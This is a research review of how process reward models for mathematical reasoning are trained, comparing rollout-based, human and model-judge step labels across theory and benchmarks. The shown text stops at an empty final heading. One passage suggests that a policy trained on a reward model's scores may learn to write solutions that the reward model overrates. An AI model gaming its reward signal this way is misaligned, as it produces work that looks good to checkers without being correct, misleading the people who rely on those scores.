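If a step's effect shows up in final answers, enough final answers might make step labels unnecessary. Two theoretical papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about this because they make different assumptions.

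Jia and colleagues compare two datasets of solutions written by a fixed policy. In the process dataset, every step comes with its own reward. The outcome dataset contains only the sum of these rewards for each solution. Their method starts from a set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and picks the function whose step rewards best add up to the observed totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted average reward of a new policy is then at most a constant times

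H^(3/2) × √(C log(R/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps in a solution, R is the number of candidate functions and n is the number of solutions in the data. C measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the new policy reaches a pair to how often the old policy does. Jia and colleagues conclude that the extra data needed without step rewards grows only as a power of H, not exponentially.

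The proof relies on many different routes passing through the same state. If the method assigns rewards that are too high before a state and too low after it, the two errors might cancel along one route. But they cannot cancel along every route if the errors before the state differ between routes, so some totals will be wrong and the fit will be worse.

Written solutions do not have this structure if the state is the whole prefix, because only one route leads to each prefix. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when discussing direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers. They note that when a language model adds tokens to its context one by one, covering states and actions amounts to covering whole solutions. C can then be enormous. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each step of a particular 11-step solution, C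 is at least 2^11, or 2,048. For 50 steps it is at least 10^15, and the number of solutions needed grows in proportion to C.

The step rewards in this theorem also differ from human judgments of validity. When the only reward is for a correct final answer, the true reward for every earlier step is zero, so a dataset listing those zeros would add no information. The theorem addresses whether outcomes are enough to train a good policy. It bounds the error in the total reward but not at each step, so it doesn't guarantee that the fitted rewards will identify where a mistake occurred.

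Jia and colleagues also analyse step rewards from rollouts. They prove that rewarding each step with its advantage under any fixed policy leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas rewarding it with its action value can give a worse policy the highest total reward.

*The Critical Horizon* asks how many final results it takes to tell whether a particular step was valid. It groups prefixes with the same mathematical content into one abstract state and assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one. It also assumes that each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, so that at most a fraction η of the difference survives, with η below 1. If the difference right after step t is Δ², measured by a standard statistical distance, a test whose two error probabilities add up to at most ε needs at least

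(1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t) × Δ²)

final results, except when the surviving difference is already large. H − t is the number of steps still to come, so the requirement grows exponentially with distance from the end. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million results, the limit is about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, it is about 32.

Suppose a completer gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the answer. From a valid prefix with 50 steps to go, it succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95^50). From an invalid prefix, it never succeeds. With eight rollouts, the valid prefix will get a hard label of 0 slightly more than half the time, because all eight will fail.

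In the formula from *The Critical Horizon*, doubling the effective number of rollouts extends the reach by only 6.6 steps when η = 0.9. The paper adds that correlation lowers the effective number, so 500 rollouts with a correlation of 0.2 count as only five independent ones. This reduction should not apply to ordinary step labelling, because rollouts sampled independently from one prefix are uncorrelated once the prefix is fixed, as the paper's own independence assumption allows. Their average keeps getting closer to the completer's true success rate as more are sampled. The exponential decay is the more serious obstacle, since a rollout from an early step must still pass through all the later ones.

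The strength of the decay depends on η, and the theory does not determine its value for a given model. If a completer carried every mistake through to a wrong answer and made no new ones, outcomes would remain fully informative about early steps. New mistakes and repairs both make outcomes less informative. The experiments with language models use GSM8K, whose problems take only two to eight steps, well short of the horizons in the paper's examples.

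The two results are compatible. *The Critical Horizon* notes that Jia and colleagues' equivalence requires bounded coverage, whereas in its own setting the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. The theory therefore does not guarantee that final answers can replace judgments of individual steps in long written solutions. A person can label a step without waiting for the solution to end, so the number of remaining steps does not weaken that label.

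## When do rollout success and step correctness disagree?

A rollout label can misjudge a step because the completer ran too few times, or because its true success rate is a poor guide to whether the step is correct. More rollouts help only with the first problem. Let c be 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the completer's probability of success from the prefix that ends with that step. With N rollouts, the squared difference between the soft label and c averages

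(q − c)² + q(1 − q)/N

The first term is the mismatch between value and correctness, which does not depend on N. The second is sampling noise, which falls as N rises. At q = 0.5 with eight rollouts, the mismatch is 0.25, eight times the noise term of about 0.03 (a standard error of 0.18). Noise is the larger term only when q is above N/(N + 1) for a correct step or below 1/(N + 1) for a wrong one. With eight rollouts, these thresholds are 0.89 and 0.11.

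Researchers often call both problems noise. Zhang and colleagues write that eight completions give a crude, high-variance estimate, but that running more may not be worthwhile. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports that both hard and soft labels agree poorly with human step labels, regardless of the number of rollouts or the completer's capability. If sampling noise were the main problem, more rollouts should have improved agreement.

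### Wrong steps that lead to right answers

Rollout success and step correctness can disagree when the completer corrects an earlier mistake. For example, a solution to 17 × 24 might begin with "17 × 20 = 320", although the correct figure is 340. A completer that keeps the mistake adds 17 × 4 = 68 and ends at 388. One that rechecks the first line changes 320 to 340 and reaches 408, so the rollout counts as a success for the incorrect step. If three in ten rollouts make this correction and the rest fail, the soft label averages 0.3, but the hard label from eight rollouts is 1 about 94% of the time because one success is enough. Sun and colleagues call such labels false positives and attribute them to language models' ability to correct errors.

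Other mistakes lead to the right answer without being corrected. To find the distance between the points (1, 2) and (4, 6), a solution might state that 1 − 4 = 3. The true difference is −3, but the next step squares it, so a completer that makes no further mistake still gets the correct distance, 5. Two mistakes can also cancel, as when a solution fails to halve one quantity and later wrongly halves another. A true conclusion can also follow a false reason, as in "91 is divisible by 3, so it is not prime", when the factors are actually 7 and 13. For prefixes like these, q can be close to 1. *Athena* keeps a step only if a weak and a strong completer give it the same label, but both would label the step with the sign error correct.

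Zhang and colleagues examined how often solutions with correct answers contain faulty reasoning. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on four sets of problems. They then randomly selected solutions with correct answers and checked the reasoning by hand. A substantial share had faulty steps, and the share was larger on harder problems.

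In *ProcessBench*, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain a wrong step rises from 3.5% on GSM8K to 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues count 161 such solutions from OlympiadBench and 259 from Omni-MATH, so if the two sources have equally many correct-answer solutions, the OlympiadBench rate is about 32%.

Flawed solutions can make up a larger share of right answers on hard problems even if each is no more likely to reach the right answer, because more of the policy's solutions are flawed. Suppose that, at any level of difficulty, all sound solutions and 5% of flawed ones reach the right answer. If 90% of a policy's solutions are sound, flawed ones make up only 0.6% of its right answers. If 10% are sound, flawed ones make up 31%.

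When a flawed solution ends in the right answer, its last step gets a rollout label of 1, although a person following Uesato and colleagues' rule would mark that step as incorrect. Rollouts can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so on a hard problem, some of the successes that raise a step's label will depend on errors made after that step.

### Correct steps that get low labels

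One step in finding the last digit of 7^102 might be to observe that 7^4 ends in 1, so the last digits repeat every four powers. The step is correct, and all that remains is to find that 102 divided by 4 has remainder 2 and that 7² ends in 9. But a small completer that often gets remainders wrong might succeed from there only 10% of the time. There would then be a 43% chance that all eight rollouts fail and the step gets a hard label of 0.

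*SCAN* compared the first error according to rollouts with the first error marked by *ProcessBench*'s annotators, using four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters as completers and eight rollouts per step. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from scratch. The rollouts put the error too early mostly on problems that the completer seldom solved. Labels that matched the annotators' came mostly from problems it usually solved.

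In the extreme case, a completer fails from every step. *ReARTeR* (2025), a paper on reasoning with retrieved documents, reports that labels on difficult questions are frequently zero, so a PRM cannot learn which step was wrong from them. The first zero would fall on step 1, even if step 1 was correct.

A correct step can also inherit a low label from an earlier mistake, as the final subtraction did in the pens example.

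When a step is correct but useless, its label measures how difficult the problem is for the completer. Suppose a problem asks for the area of a rectangle, and the first step copies "The perimeter is 20 and the length is 6" from the question. This leaves the completer's chance of success roughly unchanged. If the completer solves the problem 95% of the time, the step's soft label will be about 0.95. A similar restatement in a problem it solves 5% of the time will get a soft label of about 0.05, and a hard label of 0 in two cases out of three.

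A person would mark both restatements as valid, and Lightman and colleagues' labellers could have called them neutral. Under *Math-Shepherd*'s definition of quality as potential, neither label is a mistake, because each restatement has the same potential as the prefix before it.

Labelling a step by the change in success rate removes most of the effect of difficulty, but it makes sampling noise matter more. Under Gan and colleagues' 0.9 threshold, losing one success out of eight fails the step. If a useless step leaves the true rate at exactly 0.5, and eight rollouts are sampled independently before and after it, the second batch will have fewer successes about 40% of the time. A plain hard label would pass the same step 99.6% of the time.

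Gan and colleagues also tried a threshold of 1.1, which passes a step only if the number of successes rises. They trained a PRM with each threshold and used it to guide a search for bug-revealing tests on 437 tasks. The search succeeded on 15.1% of tasks with the 0.9 threshold and 14.0% with 1.1. They suggest that the stricter rule excludes useful steps that preserve the chance of success without raising it. This is plausible, but the difference is only five tasks.

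### The *Math-Shepherd* audit

Peiyi Wang and colleagues checked their labelling method against human judgment on 160 steps from the GSM8K training set. With LLaMA2-70B trained on MetaMATH as the completer, the hard labels matched the human ones on 86% of steps at N = 4. With a 13-billion-parameter completer, they matched on 85%. Earlier automatic methods, which compare each step with the steps of reference solutions, matched on 61% to 76%.

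Running more than four rollouts made the hard labels less accurate. Peiyi Wang and colleagues attribute this to false positives, and the hard-label formula explains why: as N grows, any wrong step with q above zero becomes more likely to pass. Suppose 70% of steps are correct, and that the completer succeeds from correct steps 60% of the time and from wrong ones 10% of the time:

| Rollouts, N | Correct steps with label 1 | Wrong steps with label 1 | Accuracy of the labels |
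|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 19% | 83% |
| 4 | 97% | 34% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 57% | 83% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 97% | 71% |

These success rates are invented, but the pattern is general. With the first few extra rollouts, most of the steps that newly pass are correct. Once nearly all correct steps pass, further rollouts mainly increase the number of wrong steps that pass. Eventually every step passes, and the accuracy equals the share of steps that are correct.

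Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as N grew. Falling sampling noise would produce this improvement, which should level off once the soft labels converge to q.

In the invented example, requiring three successes out of eight instead of one would make 95% of the labels accurate. But when Zhang and colleagues gradually raised this threshold on 3 million training samples, the resulting PRMs got worse at both choosing solutions and finding errors. Accepting any step with at least one success in eight worked best.

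Rollout success and step correctness may disagree because problems differ in difficulty. Success rates vary among correct steps and among wrong ones. A correct step in a hard problem might have a success rate of 10%, and a wrong step in an easy problem 40%, so no single threshold can classify both correctly.

The 86% figure is also limited evidence. It comes from 160 steps, so its margin of error is about five percentage points either way. Its advantage over guessing depends on how many of those steps were correct. If 130 were, calling every step correct would have scored 81%. The figure also comes from the audit's best setting, whereas the dataset was produced with a much smaller completer, eight rollouts and mostly MATH problems.

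Peiyi Wang and colleagues also tested a completer that had not been trained on the questions from which the 160 steps were taken. Its labels matched the human labels markedly less well, and the researchers concluded that a completer should learn the questions in advance. The audit may therefore be a poor guide to labels for problems the completer has not seen.

### Completers that correct themselves

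A stronger completer does not necessarily give more accurate labels, because it also repairs more wrong steps. *SCAN* found signs of this trade-off. Labels that put the first error too late were concentrated on problems the completer usually solved for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the more capable of its models, but were spread more evenly for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. On problems that the completers usually solved, the rollouts tended to place the error slightly too late. *SCAN*'s explanation is that a completer can correct the first mistake but fails once several have built up.

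*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* measured how much self-correction distorts the labels, using the human labels in the PRM800K test set as the reference. A second language model checked each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrected the step under test. If it found one, the rollout counted as a failure for that step. The table shows how often hard labels matched the human labels before and after this change, with a 14-billion-parameter model checking the rollouts. All the completers are Qwen2.5 models.

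| Completer | All successes count | Self-corrected successes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 70.6% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| Mathematics, 7B, instruction-tuned | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| General, 7B, instruction-tuned | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| General, 14B, instruction-tuned | 61.0% | 68.4% |
| General, 32B, instruction-tuned | 63.1% | 67.2% |

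Model size did not help much. The general 32-billion-parameter model gave less accurate labels than a mathematics model a twentieth of its size. The change improved the general models by 4 to 10 points and the mathematics models by 1 to 4, so the general models' labels probably contained more successes that came from explicit corrections.

After the change, about three in ten labels still differed from the human ones. Some of these must be correct steps from which the completer fails to reach the right answer. Others may be mistakes that cancel out, or that the completer fixes without saying so, for instance by writing 340 where the prefix had 320. The judge looked only for explicit corrections, and it can also make mistakes.

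These figures are well below *Math-Shepherd*'s 86%, but the two audits are hard to compare. PRM800K consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions to MATH problems, so its mistakes are probably harder to catch than those in a random sample of GSM8K steps.

The paper also gives two worked examples, which show scores from trained PRMs, not the labels. In the first, a solution wrongly treats 481 as prime (481 = 13 × 37). A PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100, while one trained after the correction for self-repair scored it 42.6. In the second, a step correctly converts a base-3 number to 23, but the ordinary PRM scored it only 40.3.

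Faulty labels cannot fully explain either score. The 481 solution ends in a wrong answer, so the rollout label for its last line must be 0, but the ordinary PRM gave that line 58.9. In the base-3 solution, only a subtraction and a conversion back remained after the low-scoring step, and finishing a correct conversion seems unlikely to have halved the completer's chances. Some of the error probably arose when the PRM generalised from its training data.

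### Comparisons with model judges

Two larger comparisons use a language model as the judge. In one, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check the steps of 860,000 solutions that they had already labelled with rollouts. The two methods agreed on the location of the error for only about 40% of the solutions.

Gan and colleagues found a similar rate in software testing, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge. Their rollout labels matched the judge's verdicts on every step in 23,100 of 55,200 solutions, or 42%. The solutions averaged three steps, so if disagreements were independent across steps, the two methods would agree on about 75% of individual steps. The overall pass rates were nearly the same, 55.9% for the rollouts and 53.0% for the judge, so the rollouts must have passed some steps that the judge rejected and failed almost as many that it accepted.

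When a rollout label and a model judge disagree, either could be wrong. For a separate test set, Gan and colleagues had people check 450 step labels, and the checkers changed 46 of them. Gan and colleagues do not say whether these labels had passed the agreement filter. If they had, about one label in ten was wrong even when the rollouts and the judge agreed.

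## How well do these models find errors compared with models trained on human judgments?

On the standard test, rollout-trained PRMs are worse than human-labelled PRMs at finding the first mistake in a solution. They do about as well on grade-school arithmetic but much worse on olympiad problems. How much of this gap comes from the labels is less certain, because the human-labelled training data also contain different problems and solutions.

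### The test

*ProcessBench* consists of 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Of these, 400 are solutions to GSM8K problems, and 1,000 each are to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half the solutions in each set reach the right answer. The model under test must identify the first wrong step or indicate that every step is correct.

A step counts as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misused concept, or if it omits a condition or justification that the argument needs. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and could consult a reference solution, but they found the olympiad problems hard. A solution entered the benchmark only if three of at most five annotators agreed on the result. About 30% of the solutions were discarded during annotation. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that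 were retained, the first three annotators all agreed on only 48%.

The score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and b the share of fully correct solutions that it passes. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of a and b, so it stays close to the lower of the two accuracies. A model that marks every solution as correct has b = 100% but a = 0%, so its F1 is 0. The overall score is the simple average of the F1 scores on the four sets.

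A PRM outputs a score for each step, so the tester also needs a cut-off. The first step that scores below the cut-off is the predicted error.

### Four sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on each of four datasets. Two were the published *Math-Shepherd* data and PRM800K, which has human labels. The other two contained the same 860,000 solutions, which they labelled once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The table gives the F1 scores.

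| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd*) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (own data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

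On GSM8K, the model trained on rollout labels for Zhang and colleagues' own data scores highest, almost six points above the model trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. On the two olympiad sets, both rollout-trained models score below 20, while the PRM800K model scores above 44, although its training data contains no problems from either set. The ranking is quite different when the same models choose among finished solutions, where the PRM800K model comes third of the four.

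The two rollout-trained models fail in opposite ways on the hard problems in Omni-MATH. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data accepts nearly everything, passing 95% of the correct solutions but locating only 4% of the errors. The model trained on Zhang and colleagues' own rollouts locates 12% of the errors but passes only 54% of the correct solutions, reporting mistakes in the rest.

False alarms like these are expected from a value function, since even correct steps have low values in problems that the completer seldom solves. On GSM8K, the completer usually succeeds unless there has been a mistake, so low values and wrong steps mostly coincide. This model finds no error in 91% of the correct solutions on GSM8K, but the share falls to 72% on MATH and 41% on OlympiadBench.

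The other model passes at least 93% of the correct solutions in every set, so difficulty does not explain its behaviour. One possible explanation is that *Math-Shepherd*'s completer had already trained on the problems it was completing. The completer may rarely have failed all eight times, which would leave the reward model with few clear examples of wrong steps on hard problems.

More rollout data did not help much. Zhang and colleagues also trained on a larger collection, with six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems, or at least 3 million solutions. The average F1 was 40.2 with both hard and soft labels, compared with 40.1 for the smaller set of 860,000. They interpret the improvement of their data over the *Math-Shepherd* data as a sign that more data still helps, but those two datasets also differ in their problems, solution writers and completers. Training on more examples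 should average out sampling noise, so the nearly unchanged score suggests that the labels' main fault is the mismatch between value and correctness.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model (ORM) built to give one score to a complete solution, by having it score every prefix of each solution. It averaged 38.9, close to their own rollout-trained PRM. It scored well above both rollout-trained models on OlympiadBench (37.6) and Omni-MATH (27.4), though it did much worse on GSM8K (43.5). Because it is about ten times their size, the comparison can't isolate the effect of label type. Still, a model can evidently locate errors about as well as a rollout-trained PRM without having learned from any step labels.

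### Right answers with wrong steps

In 521 of the flawed *ProcessBench* solutions, the final answer is right. These are the cases where outcome labels should mislead most.

Here the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data identified 3.8% of the errors, and the one trained on PRM800K identified 38.2%. These averages weight the four sets equally, even though GSM8K contributes only seven cases. Of all 521 cases, the first model identified about 19 (4%) and the second about 174 (33%).

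The *Math-Shepherd*-trained model finds few errors of any kind, so the low figure alone does not show that right answers fool it. A better check is to compare each model with itself. Subtracting the right-answer cases from the published totals gives the detection rate for flawed solutions with wrong answers. Across the three harder sets, the rates are as follows:

| Training data | Final answer wrong (1,500 solutions) | Final answer right (514 solutions) |
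|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| PRM800K | 38.4% | 33.3% |

The rollout-trained model's detection rate falls by two-thirds when the final answer is correct, while the human-labelled model's falls by about an eighth. This difference is stronger evidence than the averages that rollout labels train a model to detect signs of a wrong final answer. The human-labelled model's result is also surprising, because only about 14% of the solutions in its training set, PRM800K, reach the correct answer. The model must have learned mostly from errors that led to wrong answers, yet it detects many that did not.

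The size of the effect probably depends on the base model and the details of training as well as the labels. Although both models do poorly, the 7-billion-parameter PRM released with *Math-Shepherd* averages 13.9% on the right-answer cases, over three times as much as the model Zhang and colleagues trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data.

### How much of the gap comes from the labels?

Only two of the four rows in the comparison use the same solutions. Both rollouts and a judge labeled Zhang and colleagues' 860,000 solutions, so the difference between those rows comes from the labels. The model trained on the judge's labels scores 6.4 points higher on average. It scores 20 points higher on OlympiadBench and 16 higher on Omni-MATH, but 13 lower on GSM8K. This is good evidence that training on step judgments teaches a model something different from training on success counts, and that the difference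 is useful on hard problems.

The judge was a language model with errors of its own, though, so this result is not evidence about human labels. When the testers asked the judge directly for the first error in each solution and took a majority vote over eight attempts, it scored 61.2. The smaller PRM trained on its labels scored 46.5. A low score can therefore also reflect what the PRM failed to learn from its labels, and the size of that gap could differ between datasets.

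The 16-point gap between Zhang and colleagues' rollout labels and PRM800K has several causes. PRM800K contains only competition problems from MATH. Its solutions came from models related to GPT-4, and Lightman and colleagues chose wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly. Training on hard-to-spot mistakes might help a model find errors regardless of who or what supplied the labels. Zhang and colleagues' solutions came from the Qwen2-Math models, without comparable selection.

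The model trained on PRM800K's human labels won despite two disadvantages. PRM800K has less than a third as many samples as the rollout data. Its sample count is 264,000, but Lightman and colleagues counted only 75,000 solutions in it, so the samples cannot all be separate solutions. The test solutions also come partly from Qwen models, which makes them more like the rollout training data than like PRM800K.

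The human labels also reflect more than whether a step is valid. *ProcessBench* trained its model on PRM800K with neutral steps counted as correct, so the model did not need to learn which steps make progress. But telling neutral steps from negative ones still takes some foresight. Human annotators also miss mistakes. If the annotators of PRM800K and those of the benchmark tend to miss the same subtle mistakes, a model that learned to overlook them would not score lower on the test.

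The choice of base model can affect scores as much as the source of labels. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), from a different team, lists another PRM trained on PRM800K, built on LLemma-7B. It averages 38.4, which is 18 points below the Qwen model trained on PRM800K. It also flags errors in about 75% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. False alarms on hard problems therefore also occur with human labels, though there is good reason to expect them from a value function.

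The results may also depend on how errors are identified from the scores. If a PRM estimates value, a mistake should show up as a drop from one step to the next, rather than as a low score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests reward models on *ProcessBench* by measuring this change. For example, if a correct solution to an olympiad problem scores 0.1 after every step, a cut-off of 0.5 would reject its first step, but a test for sudden drops would pass the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues followed the benchmark's usual method of identifying errors from the scores themselves, so some of their false alarms may come from that method rather than from what the model had learned.

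A clean comparison would use labels from people, a language-model judge and rollouts for the same set of solutions, at several levels of difficulty. It would train the same base model separately on each set of labels, with the same rule for steps after the first error. Because rollout labels change with the completer, the experiment would need at least two completers of different strength. It should also test each PRM on both absolute scores and drops in score, with cut-offs chosen on problems outside the test set.

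PRM800K would suit this experiment because its problems have reference answers and its solutions already have human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues did part of it by training two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter model on PRM800K solutions, one with the human labels and one without any. The unlabelled version learns to predict error positions that a language model rates as plausible when given a batch of solutions together. Neither version uses rollouts, so the experiment does not show how rollout labels compare with human ones, but adding a third version trained on rollout labels would come close.

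Their unlabelled PRM averages about 48 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 37 when the underlying language model judges each solution separately. It scores 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. These scores are roughly twice those of Zhang and colleagues' rollout-trained model, though the unlabelled PRM has a base model twice as large. It was trained without human step labels or reference answers, so the shortage of human labels is a weak explanation for rollout-trained models' low scores on these problems.

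### A second benchmark, and the position of the error

PRMBench (Song et al., 2025) divides the task more finely, into tests of simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. The simplicity tests measure whether a PRM detects redundant steps and circular arguments, and the sensitivity tests include detecting a missing condition. Redundant steps are hard to flag with either kind of label, because they can be valid and leave the chance of success unchanged.

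In the results listed by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, the PRM released with *Math-Shepherd* scores 47.0 overall, and the Qwen model trained on the human-labelled PRM800K dataset scores 58.3. But two RLHFlow models that follow *Math-Shepherd*'s labelling method score about 54, slightly above the LLemma model trained on PRM800K, which scores 52.0. The base models also differ, and the table shows no consistent advantage for human labels.

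*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison of several automatic labels. Its method rewards steps that move a model towards the known answer. This method beats rollout labels on all the *ProcessBench* sets and scores 21.87% higher overall on PRMBench, with the largest gains in soundness. Since it also relies on the reference answer, dependence on the outcome cannot be the only problem with rollout labels, and the way an answer is turned into step labels must matter too.

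Which model finds more errors also depends on where the errors occur. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* compares, on PRMBench, a PRM trained to judge correctness with a value model trained to predict success. The PRM detects more errors in the early steps, and the value model detects more in the later ones. DeepSeek-V3 provided the judgments used to train the PRM, so the study compares correctness and value as training targets, not human and rollout labels.

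The early-step result fits the theory in *The Critical Horizon* that outcomes give less information about steps further from the end. The PRM's decline at late steps is harder to explain, since it has more text to check there but the same kind of judgment to make. The comparison also concerns the detection of wrong steps, and a model that simply scored later steps lower would detect more late errors but also flag more correct steps as wrong.

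This may put value models at a disadvantage on *ProcessBench*, where many first errors come early. In the olympiad sets, a large share of first errors fall between the second and sixth steps, while flawed solutions average almost nine steps. The first error therefore often affects the outcome only through several later steps.

### Scores in 2026

The best PRMs now find errors far more reliably than any of the four models in the label comparison, an improvement achieved by adding judgments of the steps. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had already reached averages of 73.5 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 78.3 with a 72-billion-parameter one by keeping only solutions where rollouts and a language-model judge agreed about the error. The smaller model also averaged 53.9% on solutions with right answers but wrong steps.

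The more recent model from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues scores 75.8 with 14 billion parameters and 74.3 with 4 billion. It writes an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. It was trained on a stronger language model's analyses of solutions with planted errors, then on difficult cases from PRM800K. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report a lead of 5.4 points over an earlier model, R-PRM. The lead over GenPRM, the strongest earlier PRM in their table, is 1.5 points, and the table omits the 2025 score of 78.3. The lead over GenPRM is larger on PRMBench, at 74.6 against 67.4.

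Their model reads the whole solution and its own earlier verdicts before it judges a step. In their test, including the later steps reduced the share of cases where it put the first error in the wrong place from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute this largely to exploratory steps that look wrong until later reasoning uses them. This hindsight differs from a rollout label because the later steps show how the solution uses a step, but the model isn't told whether the final answer is right. Still, using later steps to judge earlier ones fits less well with the idea that a step's correctness depends only on what comes before it.

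Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine human labels with outcomes in another way. Their PRM estimates the probability that a solution contains no unresolved error. At each step it predicts α, the chance that the step breaks a valid solution, and β, the chance that it repairs an invalid one. If the probability of validity was p before the step, it becomes

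p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

By default, training uses a fifth of PRM800K, with three outcome-labelled solutions for every human-labelled one. The human labels define what the intermediate states mean, while the outcome labels constrain only the final state. A solution counts as valid again once its mistake is repaired, but *ProcessBench* would still count the original mistake as the first error. A model that accurately estimates the probability that a solution is currently valid therefore does not necessarily locate first errors well.

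PRMs trained only on rollout labels remain near the bottom of the 2026 table. The model released with *Math-Shepherd* scored 31.5, and one of the RLHFlow models scored 26.6. The highest score, 87.9, belongs to o1-mini, a general reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The testers simply asked it to find the first error.

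## How well do they choose among finished solutions?

Rollout-trained PRMs choose among finished solutions much better than they find errors. In best-of-N tests, they pick about as many right answers as human-labelled PRMs. With stronger policies, though, both kinds often do no better than a majority vote, which needs no reward model.

### The *Math-Shepherd* results

Peiyi Wang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions to each problem and ranked them by their lowest step score. They compared this with an ORM and with self-consistency (majority voting). One of their test sets was MATH500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems answered correctly, averaged over three rounds of sampling.

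| Policy | Majority vote | ORM | Rollout-trained PRM | Vote weighted by ORM | Vote weighted by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

A weighted vote adds up the scores of solutions that give the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The PRM beat the ORM with every policy, but for DeepSeek-67B the lead was only 1.7 points (eight or nine problems). With that policy, a vote weighted by ORM scores did just as well as the PRM alone. On GSM8K, the PRM led the ORM by 0.7 to 1.4 points.

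The PRM's advantage over majority voting on MATH500 disappeared when the policy improved. Before reinforcement learning, a Mistral-7B policy scored 35.1% with voting and 37.3% with the PRM. Afterwards it scored 42.3% with voting and 41.1% with the PRM. Peiyi Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model, also built on Mistral-7B, was too weak for the improved policy. In a separate test, small reward models also did worse than voting when choosing among solutions from a 70-billion-parameter policy. The improved policy had also trained on this PRM's scores, so it may have learned to write solutions that the PRM overrates.

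On MATH, the PRM trained by Peiyi Wang and colleagues also chose better than one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K. They give two reasons. PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models that the PRM had to score, and the rollout dataset was four times as large. Neither reason concerns label quality, so the result is weak evidence that rollouts label steps better than people do. The researchers also concede that the mismatch between solutions may invalidate the comparison, and that the effect of noise in their labels is "still undetermined".

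### A comparison with a stronger policy

Zhang and colleagues reduced some of these differences by training the same base model on each dataset. The resulting four PRMs are the ones they also tested on finding errors. They used a much stronger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, to sample eight solutions per problem on seven test sets, and ranked the solutions by the product of their step scores.

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
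|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% |
| PRM, rollout labels (own data) | 65.9% |
| PRM, labels from a language-model judge | 65.3% |
| PRM, human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9% |
| PRM, rollout labels (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 64.3% |
| Perfect choice | 74.7% |

No PRM beat the vote, although a perfect choice, which finds the right answer whenever any of the eight solutions has it, would have scored much higher. The top three PRMs ranked in the reverse of their order on *ProcessBench*, where the model trained on human labels led. The model trained on *Math-Shepherd* data came last on both tests, so being bad at finding errors does not in itself help a model choose among solutions.

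The gaps are too small to support much of a ranking, so it seems safest to conclude that these PRMs choose about equally well. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the PRM trained on rollout labels averaged only one point higher than the one trained on human labels. Two-thirds of that gap comes from one test set, Minerva Math, where the rollout-trained model scored 41.9% and the human-labelled model 37.1%. On OlympiadBench the human-labelled model was slightly ahead, at 44.0% against 43.6%. When they trained on a larger rollout dataset, the average was 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft ones, so the choice between hard and soft labels changed the average about as much as the choice between rollout and human labels.

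### Why a poor judge of steps can choose well

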